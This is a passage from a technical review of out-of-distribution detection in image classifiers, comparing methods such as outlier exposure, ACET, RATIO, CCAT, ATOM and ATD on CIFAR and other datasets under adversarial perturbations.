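The benefit also depends on how good the ordinary network was. Augustin and colleagues used heavier data augmentation, and their ordinary network already scored 91.6% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure barely changed that score, to 91.4%, and lowered the score on the ImageNet subset from 91.6% to 89.8%. It still improved the other four scores and cut the MMC over all six test sets from 62.0% to 31.9%.

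### Which outliers help

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried noise, adding it to training images and using the results as outliers. The network quickly memorised the statistical pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of outliers. CEDA did better, as its benefit carried over at least to SVHN, but it used a different kind of outlier, smoothed noise that contains no recognisable image.

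Artificial images from a generator did little better. One earlier method trains a generator alongside the classifier to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. In a test by Hendrycks and colleagues, this method raised the average AUC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, and real outliers then raised it to 97.2%.

The variety of outliers seems to matter more than their number. Reducing the outlier set to 50,000 of the 80 million images made almost no difference. But when the outliers came from only ten CIFAR-100 classes, a CIFAR-10 network scored 78.5% on the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of separation. The score rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50.

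Training on real outliers doesn't guarantee good results on noise either. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of slightly larger photographs, and used images from other ImageNet classes as outliers. Its AUC was at least 97.9% on every photographic test set, but only 76.5% on Gaussian noise and 65.1% on noise made entirely of two extreme pixel values. Part of the weakness came from the score, which used only the largest probability. When they instead measured how far the whole output was from uniform, the AUC on Gaussian noise rose to 97.1%.

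The outliers most similar to the training images were again the hardest to detect. When a classifier for 365 kinds of scene was tested on 69 unfamiliar kinds, outlier exposure raised the AUC only from 61.5% to 63.1%.

### Outlier exposure under attack

Like CEDA, outlier exposure lowers confidence at each outlier but doesn't limit how fast confidence may rise nearby. Augustin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, their outlier exposure network had the highest average AUC of all the networks they tested, 96.5%. When the attack could move each outlier by an L2 distance of up to 1.0, the average fell to 8.7%. Most of that average came from uniform noise, where the worst-case AUC was 43.1%. On each of the other five test sets, the worst-case AUC was 4.0% or less.

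A much smaller perturbation is enough to defeat outlier exposure. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, which is hardly visible. The AUC of the outlier exposure network fell from 92.4% to 11.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 97.6% to 3.7% on SVHN. An ordinary network scored 13.0% and 10.6% under the same attack, so outlier exposure gave no protection. The CEDA loss did somewhat better, at 31.9% and 25.7%, but some of this advantage may not be real, since these scores are only upper bounds.

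Outlier exposure also fails on uniform noise when the attacker can make larger changes. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, searched for high-confidence points around each of 200 uniform noise images, within the region where their own network's confidence is provably near uniform. On all five training datasets, the search always found a point where the outlier exposure network was more confident than on the median real photograph. This included CIFAR-10, where the same network's AUC on unmodified uniform noise was 98.8%. For ACET, the search never succeeded on three of the datasets and succeeded at most 3.5% of the time on the other two.

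### ACET with natural outliers

Meinke and Hein's version of ACET used Tiny Images instead of smoothed noise. Augustin and colleagues also used Tiny Images, but they replaced the largest log confidence with the outlier exposure loss, and the L-infinity radius of 0.3 with an L2 radius of 1.0. The table gives the AUC of their CIFAR-10 networks, in per cent, before and after an attack within that L2 radius.

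| Outliers | Outlier exposure | Outlier exposure, attacked | ACET | ACET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.5 | 43.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Smoothed noise | 99.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 84.5 |
| SVHN | 99.4 | 0.6 | 93.6 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.4 | 2.7 | 90.4 | 69.9 |
| LSUN classrooms | 99.6 | 4.0 | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| ImageNet subset | 89.8 | 1.5 | 91.0 | 72.8 |
| Average | 96.5 | 8.7 | 94.7 | 81.9 |

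ACET scored about two points lower on unmodified outliers but 73 points higher under attack. It also protected against outliers from datasets it had not trained on, including CIFAR-100 images, which noise training did not protect against. Its accuracy was lower, at 94.1% against 96.4% for outlier exposure, but its network was also smaller, with 18 layers instead of 50.

ACET does worse than outlier exposure on unmodified outliers, but the gap varies between studies. In Meinke and Hein's comparison, ACET scored 86.9% on CIFAR-100, about the same as the ordinary network's 87.3% and far below the 95.3% of outlier exposure. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, where the training radius was only 0.01 per pixel value, ACET scored 90.7%, close to the 92.4% of outlier exposure, and still scored 74.5% under attack. A small radius probably makes the task easier,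 because the network can remain confident about more of the images near an outlier.

Both methods also make a network underconfident about real photographs. Before rescaling the logits, Augustin and colleagues measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 14.1% for outlier exposure and 31.5% for ACET, compared with 4.8% for ordinary training. They explain that the network learned to give lower confidence because half of the training images were outliers. Rescaling reduced the gap to 6.5% for outlier exposure and 6.7% for ACET.

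### Unstable training

The ACET network in the table has 18 layers because Augustin and colleagues could not train a larger one. With 50 layers, the 20-step attack used in training was often too weak to find the most confident point near an outlier. The training loss then did not penalize the remaining overconfidence, and the network gradually became less robust. They tried up to 40 steps, but training still repeatedly produced networks with close to 10% average confidence on real test photographs. Such a network is never overconfident about an outlier, but its confidence is useless. On CIFAR-100, training failed even with 18 layers, and they reported no ACET results for that dataset. RATIO, which adds adversarial training on the real images, did not have this problem.

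Natural outliers probably contribute to the instability. The original ACET loss was based on the assumption that the outliers and their surroundings contain practically no real training images. This is a safe assumption for noise but not for pictures from the web. According to *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tiny Images still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after the CIFAR images themselves were removed. If the outlier set includes a picture of a frog, the loss penalizes high confidence on that picture and everything near it, while training on the labelled images rewards high confidence on frogs. The network can reduce this conflict by becoming less confident about everything.

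### After 80 Million Tiny Images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew the dataset, after Birhane and Prabhu exposed offensive and prejudicial images in it (*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2022).

The early papers took their outliers from Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of that collection, so the outliers came from the same source as the training images. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* used OpenImages, another large photo collection, as its main outlier set but got somewhat better results with Tiny Images, which it attributes to this shared source. Now that Tiny Images has been withdrawn, developers who use other outliers may see a smaller benefit than the early papers reported.

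A common replacement is a cleaned subset of 300,000 images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich explain in their code repository, *outlier exposure*, that they removed images with divisive metadata and images belonging to the classes of CIFAR or of two scene datasets often used for testing. *DOS* (2023) uses this subset alongside a shrunken version of ImageNet. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also uses it, and reports that outlier exposure reaches an average AUC of 98.6% on CIFAR-10 and 89.4% on CIFAR-100, so the method evidently does not need the full collection. Some papers still use the original data, including *BackMix* (2025), which takes its outlier set from Hendrycks and colleagues.

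Much of the newer work keeps the basic objective but changes either the outliers or the penalty on them. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that blend outliers with training images, perturb them adversarially or generate photorealistic ones. The paper's own method, RecOE, changes the penalty. It learns two small sets of directions in the network's internal features, one for reconstructing the features of training images and one for those of outliers. At test time, it rejects an image if the outlier directions reconstruct its features relatively well. RecOE does not use the softmax output to detect outliers, so a good detection score would not mean that the classifier's confidence on them is low.

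## Training for both kinds of robustness at once

The outlier methods of 2018 and 2019 protect real images poorly against adversarial attacks. Augustin and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 with attacks within an L2 radius of 0.5. The accuracy of their outlier exposure network fell from 96.4% to zero. Their ACET network kept 52.3%, compared with 70.4% for a network adversarially trained at that radius. Because ACET perturbs the outliers and adversarial training perturbs the real images, one training objective can include both. Augustin and colleagues call this combination RATIO, for robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution.

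### The RATIO objective

RATIO minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon_i} -\log p_y(x') \right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[ \max_{\|z'-z\|_2 \le \varepsilon_o} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z') \right]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training, which trains the classifier to predict the true label $y$ at the worst point $x'$ within $\varepsilon_i$ of each real image. The second term is ACET, which trains it to give every class the same probability at the worst point $z'$ within $\varepsilon_o$ of each outlier $z$. With ten classes, the outlier loss is 2.3 when every class gets 10%, and 8.2 when one class gets 99.9% and the others share the remainder equally.

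The weight λ is the number of outliers expected per real image when the classifier is in use. Augustin and colleagues trained on equal numbers of each, which corresponds to λ = 1.

One training step on CIFAR-10 works as follows:

1. Take 128 labelled training images and 128 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. Move each labelled image for seven steps of length 0.1, staying within an L2 radius of 0.25 or 0.5. The search raises the largest wrong logit relative to the correct one and keeps the worst point on its path.
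3. Move each outlier within a radius of 1.0 to increase the loss against the uniform output. This search takes 20 steps early in training and up to 40 later.
4. Add the two losses and adjust the weights to reduce the sum.

The network never trains on an unperturbed image. Because of the long search around the outliers, RATIO needs roughly four to six times as many gradient computations as adversarial training alone, counting one per search step and one for the final update.

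### Results on CIFAR-10

All results in the table are percentages. Augustin and colleagues measured robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and worst-case AUC at a radius of 1.0.

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUC | Worst-case AUC | MMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 | 62.0 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 | 39.1 |
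| AT, radius 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| AT, radius 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 | 55.2 |
| RATIO, radius 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 83.6 | 31.9 |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 | 33.9 |

RATIO at radius 0.25 had nearly the same robust accuracy as adversarial training at 0.5, and its clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Its confidence on outliers was 22 points lower and its worst-case AUC 27 points higher. However, the two models differ in both radius and loss. With the radius fixed at 0.25, adding the outlier term raised robust accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. At 0.5, adding it improved all five figures.

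The smaller radius does make RATIO less robust to stronger attacks. When the attacker could move real images by an L2 distance of 1.0, RATIO at 0.25 classified 34.2% correctly, compared with 38.2% for adversarial training at 0.5 and 44.1% for RATIO at 0.5.

On uniform noise, RATIO at 0.25 had an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 83.2% for adversarial training at 0.5. RATIO's AUC was still 99.8% when an attacker could perturb the noise. Exposure to unrelated photographs probably explains the result on unmodified noise, since plain outlier exposure did almost as well there. Perturbing the outliers during training explains RATIO's advantage under attack, where plain outlier exposure did far worse.

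RATIO helped less consistently on the other unmodified outliers. The AUC on classrooms rose to 98.3%, above the ordinary network's 95.6%. On SVHN, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, RATIO only reversed the loss from adversarial training, with AUCs within half a point of the ordinary network's. On smoothed noise, its AUC was about 92.5%, inferred from its average, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary network.

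### Other datasets

RATIO had less success on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUC | Worst-case AUC | MMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 0.4 | 51.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 81.4 | 0.0 | 91.9 | 14.6 | 21.8 |
| AT, radius 0.5 | 70.6 | 43.2 | 75.6 | 29.9 | 45.8 |
| AT, radius 0.25 | 75.8 | 37.3 | 79.4 | 24.8 | 47.1 |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 74.4 | 42.4 | 86.9 | 54.5 | 31.0 |

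The RATIO network lost 7 points of accuracy compared with ordinary training, and its average worst-case AUC was close to the 50% of random guessing. That average includes 97.5% on uniform noise, without which it falls to about 46%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which resemble the training images most, the worst-case AUC was 28.9%, only slightly above the 27.3% from adversarial training at radius 0.5. Without an attack, RATIO's AUC on those photographs was lower than the ordinary network's (73.2% against 81.1%).

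On SVHN, by contrast, RATIO at radius 0.25 reached an accuracy of 96.8% and a worst-case AUC of 97.5%, compared with an AUC of 48.3% for adversarial training at the same radius. Augustin and colleagues consider this an easier task because Tiny Images pictures look very different from house numbers.

On Restricted ImageNet, RATIO at radius 1.75 had an AUC under attack of at least 86.5% on every outlier set. On this dataset, larger RATIO networks had lost more clean accuracy than expected, so training also included unperturbed images.

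### Underconfidence on real images

Before rescaling, the RATIO network at radius 0.25 was much less confident about real photographs than its accuracy justified. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 26.1% on held-out CIFAR-10 images and 22.8% on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training at radius 0.5 had a gap of 2.0% on CIFAR-10.

The objective encourages this. Suppose a picture is equally likely to be a labelled frog or an outlier. The loss is then smallest when the network gives frog the average of the two target probabilities, (100% + 10%)/2, or 55%. That probability is appropriate when half the pictures are outliers, but it is too low when all of them are real frogs.

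Augustin and colleagues corrected the problem by dividing the logits by 0.43, which more than doubles every gap between them. With two classes, for example, a confidence of 73% becomes 91%. The held-out calibration error fell to 4.6%, but the rescaling also raises confidence on outliers. The MMC of 33.9% in the CIFAR-10 table already includes this increase.

Without rescaling of its logits, the RATIO network had a calibration error of 20.0% on real test images alone, but only 6.6% when half the test images were randomly labelled outliers. Rescaling therefore makes sense for a developer who expects few outliers, but the original logits may work better if outliers are common.

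### Why the outlier term helps on real images

Training on outliers makes a network more robust on real images, even though the two losses reward opposite outputs. Augustin and colleagues point out that both losses also reward an output that stays constant throughout a small ball around the input. A network that learns to ignore faint misleading patterns around an outlier may therefore also ignore them around a real image. Their ACET network had never trained on a perturbed real image and still classified 52.3% of attacked test images correctly, which supports this explanation.

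They also suggest that the outliers reduce overfitting. Adversarially trained networks tend to lose robust accuracy on test images late in training because they fit the training set too closely. RATIO uses twice as many images per step, and its robust accuracy peaked at the end of training. However, Augustin and colleagues stopped the adversarially trained networks at their best point, so late overfitting alone cannot explain RATIO's lead.

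Under the second explanation, any additional images might help. Adding images without perturbing them is clearly not enough, since outlier exposure did this with the same Tiny Images pictures and had a robust accuracy of zero. But additional images can help a lot when they are used in adversarial training. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a robust accuracy of 63.4% on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training with a million generated images, compared with at most 55.5% for the methods it lists without extra data. The network architecture was the same, though the number of training epochs may have differed. These figures are for an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and cannot be compared directly with RATIO's.

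At radius 0.25, the outlier term raised robust accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100, but only 1.8 on SVHN. Tiny Images is the source of both CIFAR datasets and looks nothing like SVHN. This pattern is also consistent with both explanations, because outliers that resemble the training images would be more useful as additional data and would also better train the classifier to ignore the relevant misleading patterns.

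A more informative control would perturb the same Tiny Images pictures within the same radius but train the network to keep its original prediction on them instead of giving the uniform output. If robust accuracy rose just as much, the uniform target would matter only for confidence on outliers. None of the networks in the main comparison was trained this way.

### An adversarially trained background class

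Sehwag and colleagues explored giving outliers their own label, an additional background class, and training the network on perturbed outliers alongside perturbed real images. The network then has K + 1 outputs, and the background class is the correct answer throughout the ball around an outlier.

This target is easier to meet than a uniform output. Suppose static produces a logit of 5 for frog and 0 for the other nine classes. To produce a uniform output, the network must make all ten logits equal. With a background class, it can leave those logits unchanged and give the background a logit of 10. The probability of frog is then only 0.7%, compared with 10% under a uniform output.

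Sehwag and colleagues found that adding a small number of OOD adversarial examples to robust training could make a network more resistant to such attacks, even when the attacks started from datasets left out of training. A background class might only learn to recognise its training outliers, as the retrained ImageNet network of Nguyen and colleagues apparently did with computer-patterned images. The resistance to attacks from other datasets suggests that Sehwag and colleagues' network learned something more general from the perturbed outliers. It could still make confident errors on images that resemble neither the outliers nor the real images, because training applies no loss to such images.

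### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

RATIO and the background class both need a collection of outliers. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, propose a method, CCAT, that uses only the labelled images. They suspect that adversarial training generalises poorly because it demands high confidence throughout each perturbation ball, and high confidence cannot sensibly continue into arbitrary regions outside it. CCAT therefore makes the label fade as the perturbation grows:

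$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\, e_y + \big(1 - \lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left( 1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right) \right)^{\rho}$$

Here $e_y$ gives the true class a probability of 100%, $\mathbf{1}/K$ gives every class the same probability, and λ is unrelated to the weight in RATIO. The clean image keeps its full label, and the label becomes uniform at the edge of the ball. Stutz and colleagues set the exponent ρ to 10, which makes the label approach uniform quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, a perturbation of one tenth of the radius lowers the target for the true class to 41%, and one of half the radius lowers it to 10.1%. At their CIFAR-10 radius of 0.03, one tenth of the radius is less than one step on the 0–255 scale.

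Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their full labels. For the other half, 40 steps of PGD search for the perturbation that maximizes the network's confidence in any wrong class, and the network learns to predict the faded label for the perturbed image.

A network trained with CCAT only has to give an attacked image low confidence, so that a confidence threshold can reject it, and does not have to classify it correctly. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to let through 99% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly, and applied the same rule to every other network. Their robust error is the number of test images that an attacker can push past the threshold with a wrong label, divided by the number that can pass it with any label under a perturbation within the radius.

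To test confidence on noise, they started from uniform noise images and searched within an L-infinity radius of 0.03 for the point where the classifier was most confident. These are their CIFAR-10 results in per cent; lower is better in every column.

| Training | Error on clean images, no rejection | Robust error, L-infinity 0.03 | Robust error, L2 radius 2 | Perturbed noise that passes the threshold |
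|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| AT, half of the images clean | 16.6 | 62.7 | 98.4 | 75.0 |
| AT, perturbed images only | 19.4 | 59.9 | 98.3 | 72.5 |
| TRADES | 15.2 | 43.5 | 70.9 | 76.2 |
| CCAT | 10.1 | 68.4 | 52.2 | 0.0 |

None of the perturbed noise passed the CCAT network's threshold, although the network had never trained on noise or any other outlier. The same was true on MNIST and SVHN. For the adversarially trained networks, 100% of the perturbed noise passed the threshold on MNIST and at least 81% did on SVHN.

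This supports part of the original idea. Training a network to have low confidence near real images can also lower its confidence on noise far from them. The result does not show that training for full confidence across the ball causes overconfidence on noise, because the ordinary network had no such training and let through even more noise than the adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training seems to leave an existing problem largely in place, while CCAT trains the network to give low-confidence outputs near real images, which it can extend to inputs farther away, although the objective does not guarantee that it will.

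CCAT also kept more of its clean accuracy than adversarial training did. Stutz and colleagues explain this with an example of two points, one from each of two classes, exactly ε apart. Adversarial training can move each point onto the other, so the classifier is trained on both labels at both locations and learns to predict the more common class at each. If 30% of the data belong to the rarer class, the error is 30%. In CCAT, the target label for a point moved the full distance ε is uniform over the classes, so the clean label at that location determines the prediction.

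The drawback is that the protection depends on rejection. At half the radius, the target is almost uniform, so training does little to keep the correct class ranked first. An attacker who cannot get a frog classified as a ship may still get it rejected, which is harmless if a person can look at the picture but serious if the system needs an immediate answer. Even with rejection, CCAT did worse than adversarial training against the attack it had trained on, with a robust error of 68.4% compared with 62.7% or less. It did much better against the L2 attack, which none of the networks in the table, except possibly TRADES, resisted to any useful degree.

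CCAT is also harder to attack, which makes its results less certain. On SVHN, the strongest single attack run produced a robust error of 23.6%, but combining the worst results of 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the same change raised the error only from 52.1% to 56.0%. A more thorough search might likewise find some noise images that CCAT classifies confidently. The main results include noise and corrupted test images but no unrelated photographs from other datasets.

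### Energy-based training

More recent classifiers often work with energy instead of confidence. The energy of an image is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

An image's energy is low when at least one logit is high. Grathwohl and colleagues interpret low energy to mean that the image is likely under the model.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) perturbed only the outliers. They took about 10,000 artificial images from a generator, moved each one gradient-sign step towards lower energy, and trained the classifier to give uniform output on the perturbed images. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, this improved the average AUC over eight outlier sets, including Gaussian and uniform noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 94.4% against 94.5%.

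Botschen and colleagues also tried perturbing real images to raise their energy, but gave it up because performance became much worse. This need not contradict RATIO, because they trained for low energy near each real image, whereas RATIO trains for the correct label there. Their networks never fell to the level of random guessing on attacked outliers, but this is weaker evidence than RATIO's because the attack took only one step.

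Dual adversarial training (DAT), which Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, is closer to RATIO in form. It adds an energy loss to adversarial training on real images:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log \sigma(-E(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[\log\big(1 - \sigma(-E(z'))\big)\big]$$

The logistic function σ turns an energy into a probability that the image is real. DAT makes the contrasting images $z'$ by starting from Tiny Images pictures and following the gradient towards lower energy. It can also start from pure noise. The network learns to give real images low energy and these altered images high energy. Yin and colleagues start with adversarial training alone, or with an existing robust classifier, and then add the energy loss.

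DAT and RATIO both search from outliers, but RATIO penalises confidence directly, while DAT controls energy. High energy means only that all the logits are low. The gaps between them can still be large, so confidence can still be high, as it was when the energy-based classifier JEM labelled static. Yin and colleagues present DAT mainly as a way to generate realistic images and classify robustly, and they describe RATIO as explicitly designed for robust outlier detection.

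Low energy, like high confidence, is not a reliable sign of a real image, so a detector that rejects images by energy instead of confidence can also fail. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026), a replication of JEM on CIFAR-10, connects one of the model's failures to an older finding that image generators can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to images like their training data.

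Jiang and colleagues combine three losses in a classifier called EB-JDAT. The first lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the network generates from noise. The second reduces the energy gap between each real image and a version perturbed to raise its energy the most. The third trains the network to predict the true label of the perturbed image. The best version classified 90.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 66.1% under AutoAttack at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Most of this robustness did not come from the energy losses. Switching both off in a slightly weaker version lowered robust accuracy only from 64.6% to 63.0%, although training then collapsed after 41 epochs.

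One check of EB-JDAT's robustness is hard to interpret. Attacks made for a different network left the weaker version of EB-JDAT with 39.1% accuracy, far below its 64.9% under a direct PGD attack. Direct attacks should normally be stronger, so the PGD attack may have missed many adversarial examples. But a TRADES network also did much worse in the transfer test than under direct attack, so the transferred perturbations may have been larger. Jiang and colleagues do not state the radius of those perturbations. They also report no tests on noise or unrelated photographs, so EB-JDAT's confidence on such inputs is unknown.

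## Detectors and certified bounds for perturbed outliers

An out-of-distribution detector gives every image a familiarity score and rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold. Softmax confidence is one such score. Others measure how close an image's internal features lie to those of the training images, or come from a separate network. Worst-case AUC allows the attacker to perturb only the outliers, but an attacker can also perturb a real image until the detector rejects it. With $s$ for the score, $x$ for a real image and $z$ for an outlier, the two attacks search for

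$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} s(x+\delta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} s(z+\delta) .$$

In a car that reads traffic signs, the attack on an outlier could make the car mistake a mailbox for a speed limit sign, and the attack on an image of a real sign could make the car miss it.

### Attacks on both sides

A detector can resist one attack and fail completely against the other. In the hypothetical example below, two detectors score the same photograph and the same outlier. Each cell gives the photograph's score first, then the outlier's.

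| Detector | No attack | Attack on outlier | Attack on photograph | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.4 |
| B | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.6 |

Detector A's score is nearly flat around the outlier but steep around the photograph. It would get a perfect result on a test that perturbs only outliers, even though a small change to the photograph makes the photograph look less familiar than the outlier. Detector B's score moves by 0.3 under either attack. It still ranks the pair correctly after one attack, but both together move the scores by 0.6, which exceeds the original gap of 0.5 and reverses the ranking. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues consider attacks on only one of the two sides more realistic, and include the double attack to show how far the scores can shift (*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not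 Robust!*, 2022).

The attack also has to target the detector's score. Azizmalayeri's group retested OSAD, a defence that combines adversarial training on real images with denoising layers. An attack designed to change class labels left its detection AUC at 81.3%. An attack on the detection score lowered the AUC to 54.4%, even though the network still classified 77.7% of the images correctly.

### ALOE and ATOM

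*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) introduces ALOE, which perturbs both real images and outliers during training. ALOE uses the same objective as RATIO, but with an L-infinity radius instead of an L2 radius. The original radius for CIFAR-10 was only 1/255, which allows each pixel value to change by at most one brightness step. A variant, AOE, perturbs only the real images.

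ATOM, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, developed, perturbs only the outliers and gives them an extra class, K + 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[ \max_{\|z'-z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_{K+1}(z') \right]$$

The familiarity score is low when the probability of the extra class is high. Half of the outliers in each batch stay unperturbed, so that the detector also works without an attack.

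ATOM's main addition is how it chooses outliers. Most pictures in a large collection are easy to tell from the training images, so training on them improves the detector little. Before each epoch, ATOM therefore draws 400,000 pictures from Tiny Images and sorts them by the network's predicted probability that they belong to the extra class, lowest first, so the hardest to tell from training images come first. For CIFAR-10, it skips the first 50,000, because they may show CIFAR-10 classes such as frogs or trucks, and trains on the next 100,000. For CIFAR-100, it skips 200,000. With outliers from a shrunken version of ImageNet, which overlaps less with the training images, skipping none worked best.

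Chen and colleagues tested the detectors on six collections of unrelated photographs and textures, adding a small L-infinity perturbation to each outlier. They set the threshold so that 95% of real images pass. The figures below are percentages for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Outliers that pass, no attack | Outliers that pass under attack | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7 | 99.9 | 0.3 |
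| ACET | 12.3 | 74.5 | 78.1 |
| ATOM without perturbation | 1.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| ATOM with random outliers | 2.7 | 44.3 | 68.6 |
| ATOM | 1.7 | 20.6 | 88.9 |

Selection alone gave no protection against the attack, but when training also perturbed the outliers, selection more than halved the share of perturbed outliers that passed. The protection did not extend to every kind of change. In another test, the attacker made 75 versions of each outlier with fog, blur and other common disturbances, and kept the one that looked most familiar. The share of these outliers that passed was 25.3% on CIFAR-10 and 93.2% on CIFAR-100.

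Chen and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that selected outliers reduce the number of real images a detector needs. There, real images follow a $d$-dimensional Gaussian distribution and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. Finding a suitable ball takes on the order of $d/\gamma^2$ real images without outliers and $d/\gamma^4$ with selected ones, where γ describes the margin between real images and outliers. If $d$ is 3,072 and γ is $d^{1/8}$, or about 2.7, these are roughly 410 and 55 images, ignoring constants and logarithms. But this may require an enormous number of outliers, because the general bound on their number grows exponentially with $\gamma^4$, which is 55 here. Far fewer are enough if the outliers surround the real images evenly, but pictures from the web are unlikely to do so.

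ATOM's training loss ignores perturbations of real images, which left it highly vulnerable to them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATOM with 100 steps of PGD at radius 8/255. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was 92.5% without an attack and 72.8% when they perturbed the outliers, but only 8.9% when they perturbed the real images. ATOM thus behaved much like detector A.

### A detector built on adversarially trained features

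Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the main existing detectors and averaged the results over eight outlier sets. They trained the defences, including ALOE, at radius 8/255. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with AUC in per cent. All the detectors except ATOM and their own method, ATD, use softmax confidence.

| Detector | No attack | Attack on real images | Attack on outliers | Attack on both |
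|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard adversarial training | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| HAT | 77.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| AOE | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

HAT is a variant of adversarial training that loses less clean accuracy. It trains without outliers, yet it did slightly better than ALOE when the attack perturbed only outliers or both outliers and in-distribution images. ALOE differs from AOE by perturbing the outliers in training, which improved the AUC under attack on outliers by only about one point. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that training outliers help only if they resemble the test outliers, which they rarely do.

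ATD, short for adversarially trained discriminator, uses features from a HAT network, $f$, with the last layer removed. A small second network, the discriminator $D$, estimates the probability that the features come from a real image. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $u$ into artificial features and learns to fool the discriminator, which learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \min_{x'} D(f(x'))\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log\big(1 - \max_{z'} D(f(z'))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\log\big(1 - D(G(u))\big)\Big]$$

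The perturbed images $x'$ and $z'$ lie within 8/255 of a real image and an outlier, respectively, and α is 0.5. The outliers come from Food-101, a dataset of food photographs. The artificial features cover a wider range of unfamiliar input. ATD does not perturb them, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator and further attacks make training unstable.

Much of ATD's strength comes from the HAT features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced them with features from an ordinary network, the AUC under the double attack fell from 69.3% to 2.9%. When they kept the HAT features but did not perturb the discriminator's training images, the AUC was still 51.1%. Adversarial training on real images therefore seems to provide features that a detector can use, even though the trained network's own confidence separates outliers poorly.

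ATD did almost as well against AutoAttack, with an AUC of 68.8% under the double attack. On CIFAR-100, the AUC was 87.7% without an attack, about 73% under either attack alone and 55.3% under both. ATD's eight test sets contain no noise images, so the results don't show how it treats noise. ATD also does not change the classifier's softmax output, so a system using it could reject an outlier that the classifier still assigns to a class with high confidence.

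*RODEO* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a detector trained with outliers adapted to the training data. Without adversarial training, its detection score on CIFAR-10 was 93.1% on unperturbed images and zero under 1,000 steps of PGD. With adversarial training, the scores were 87.4% and 70.2%.

### Training without outliers

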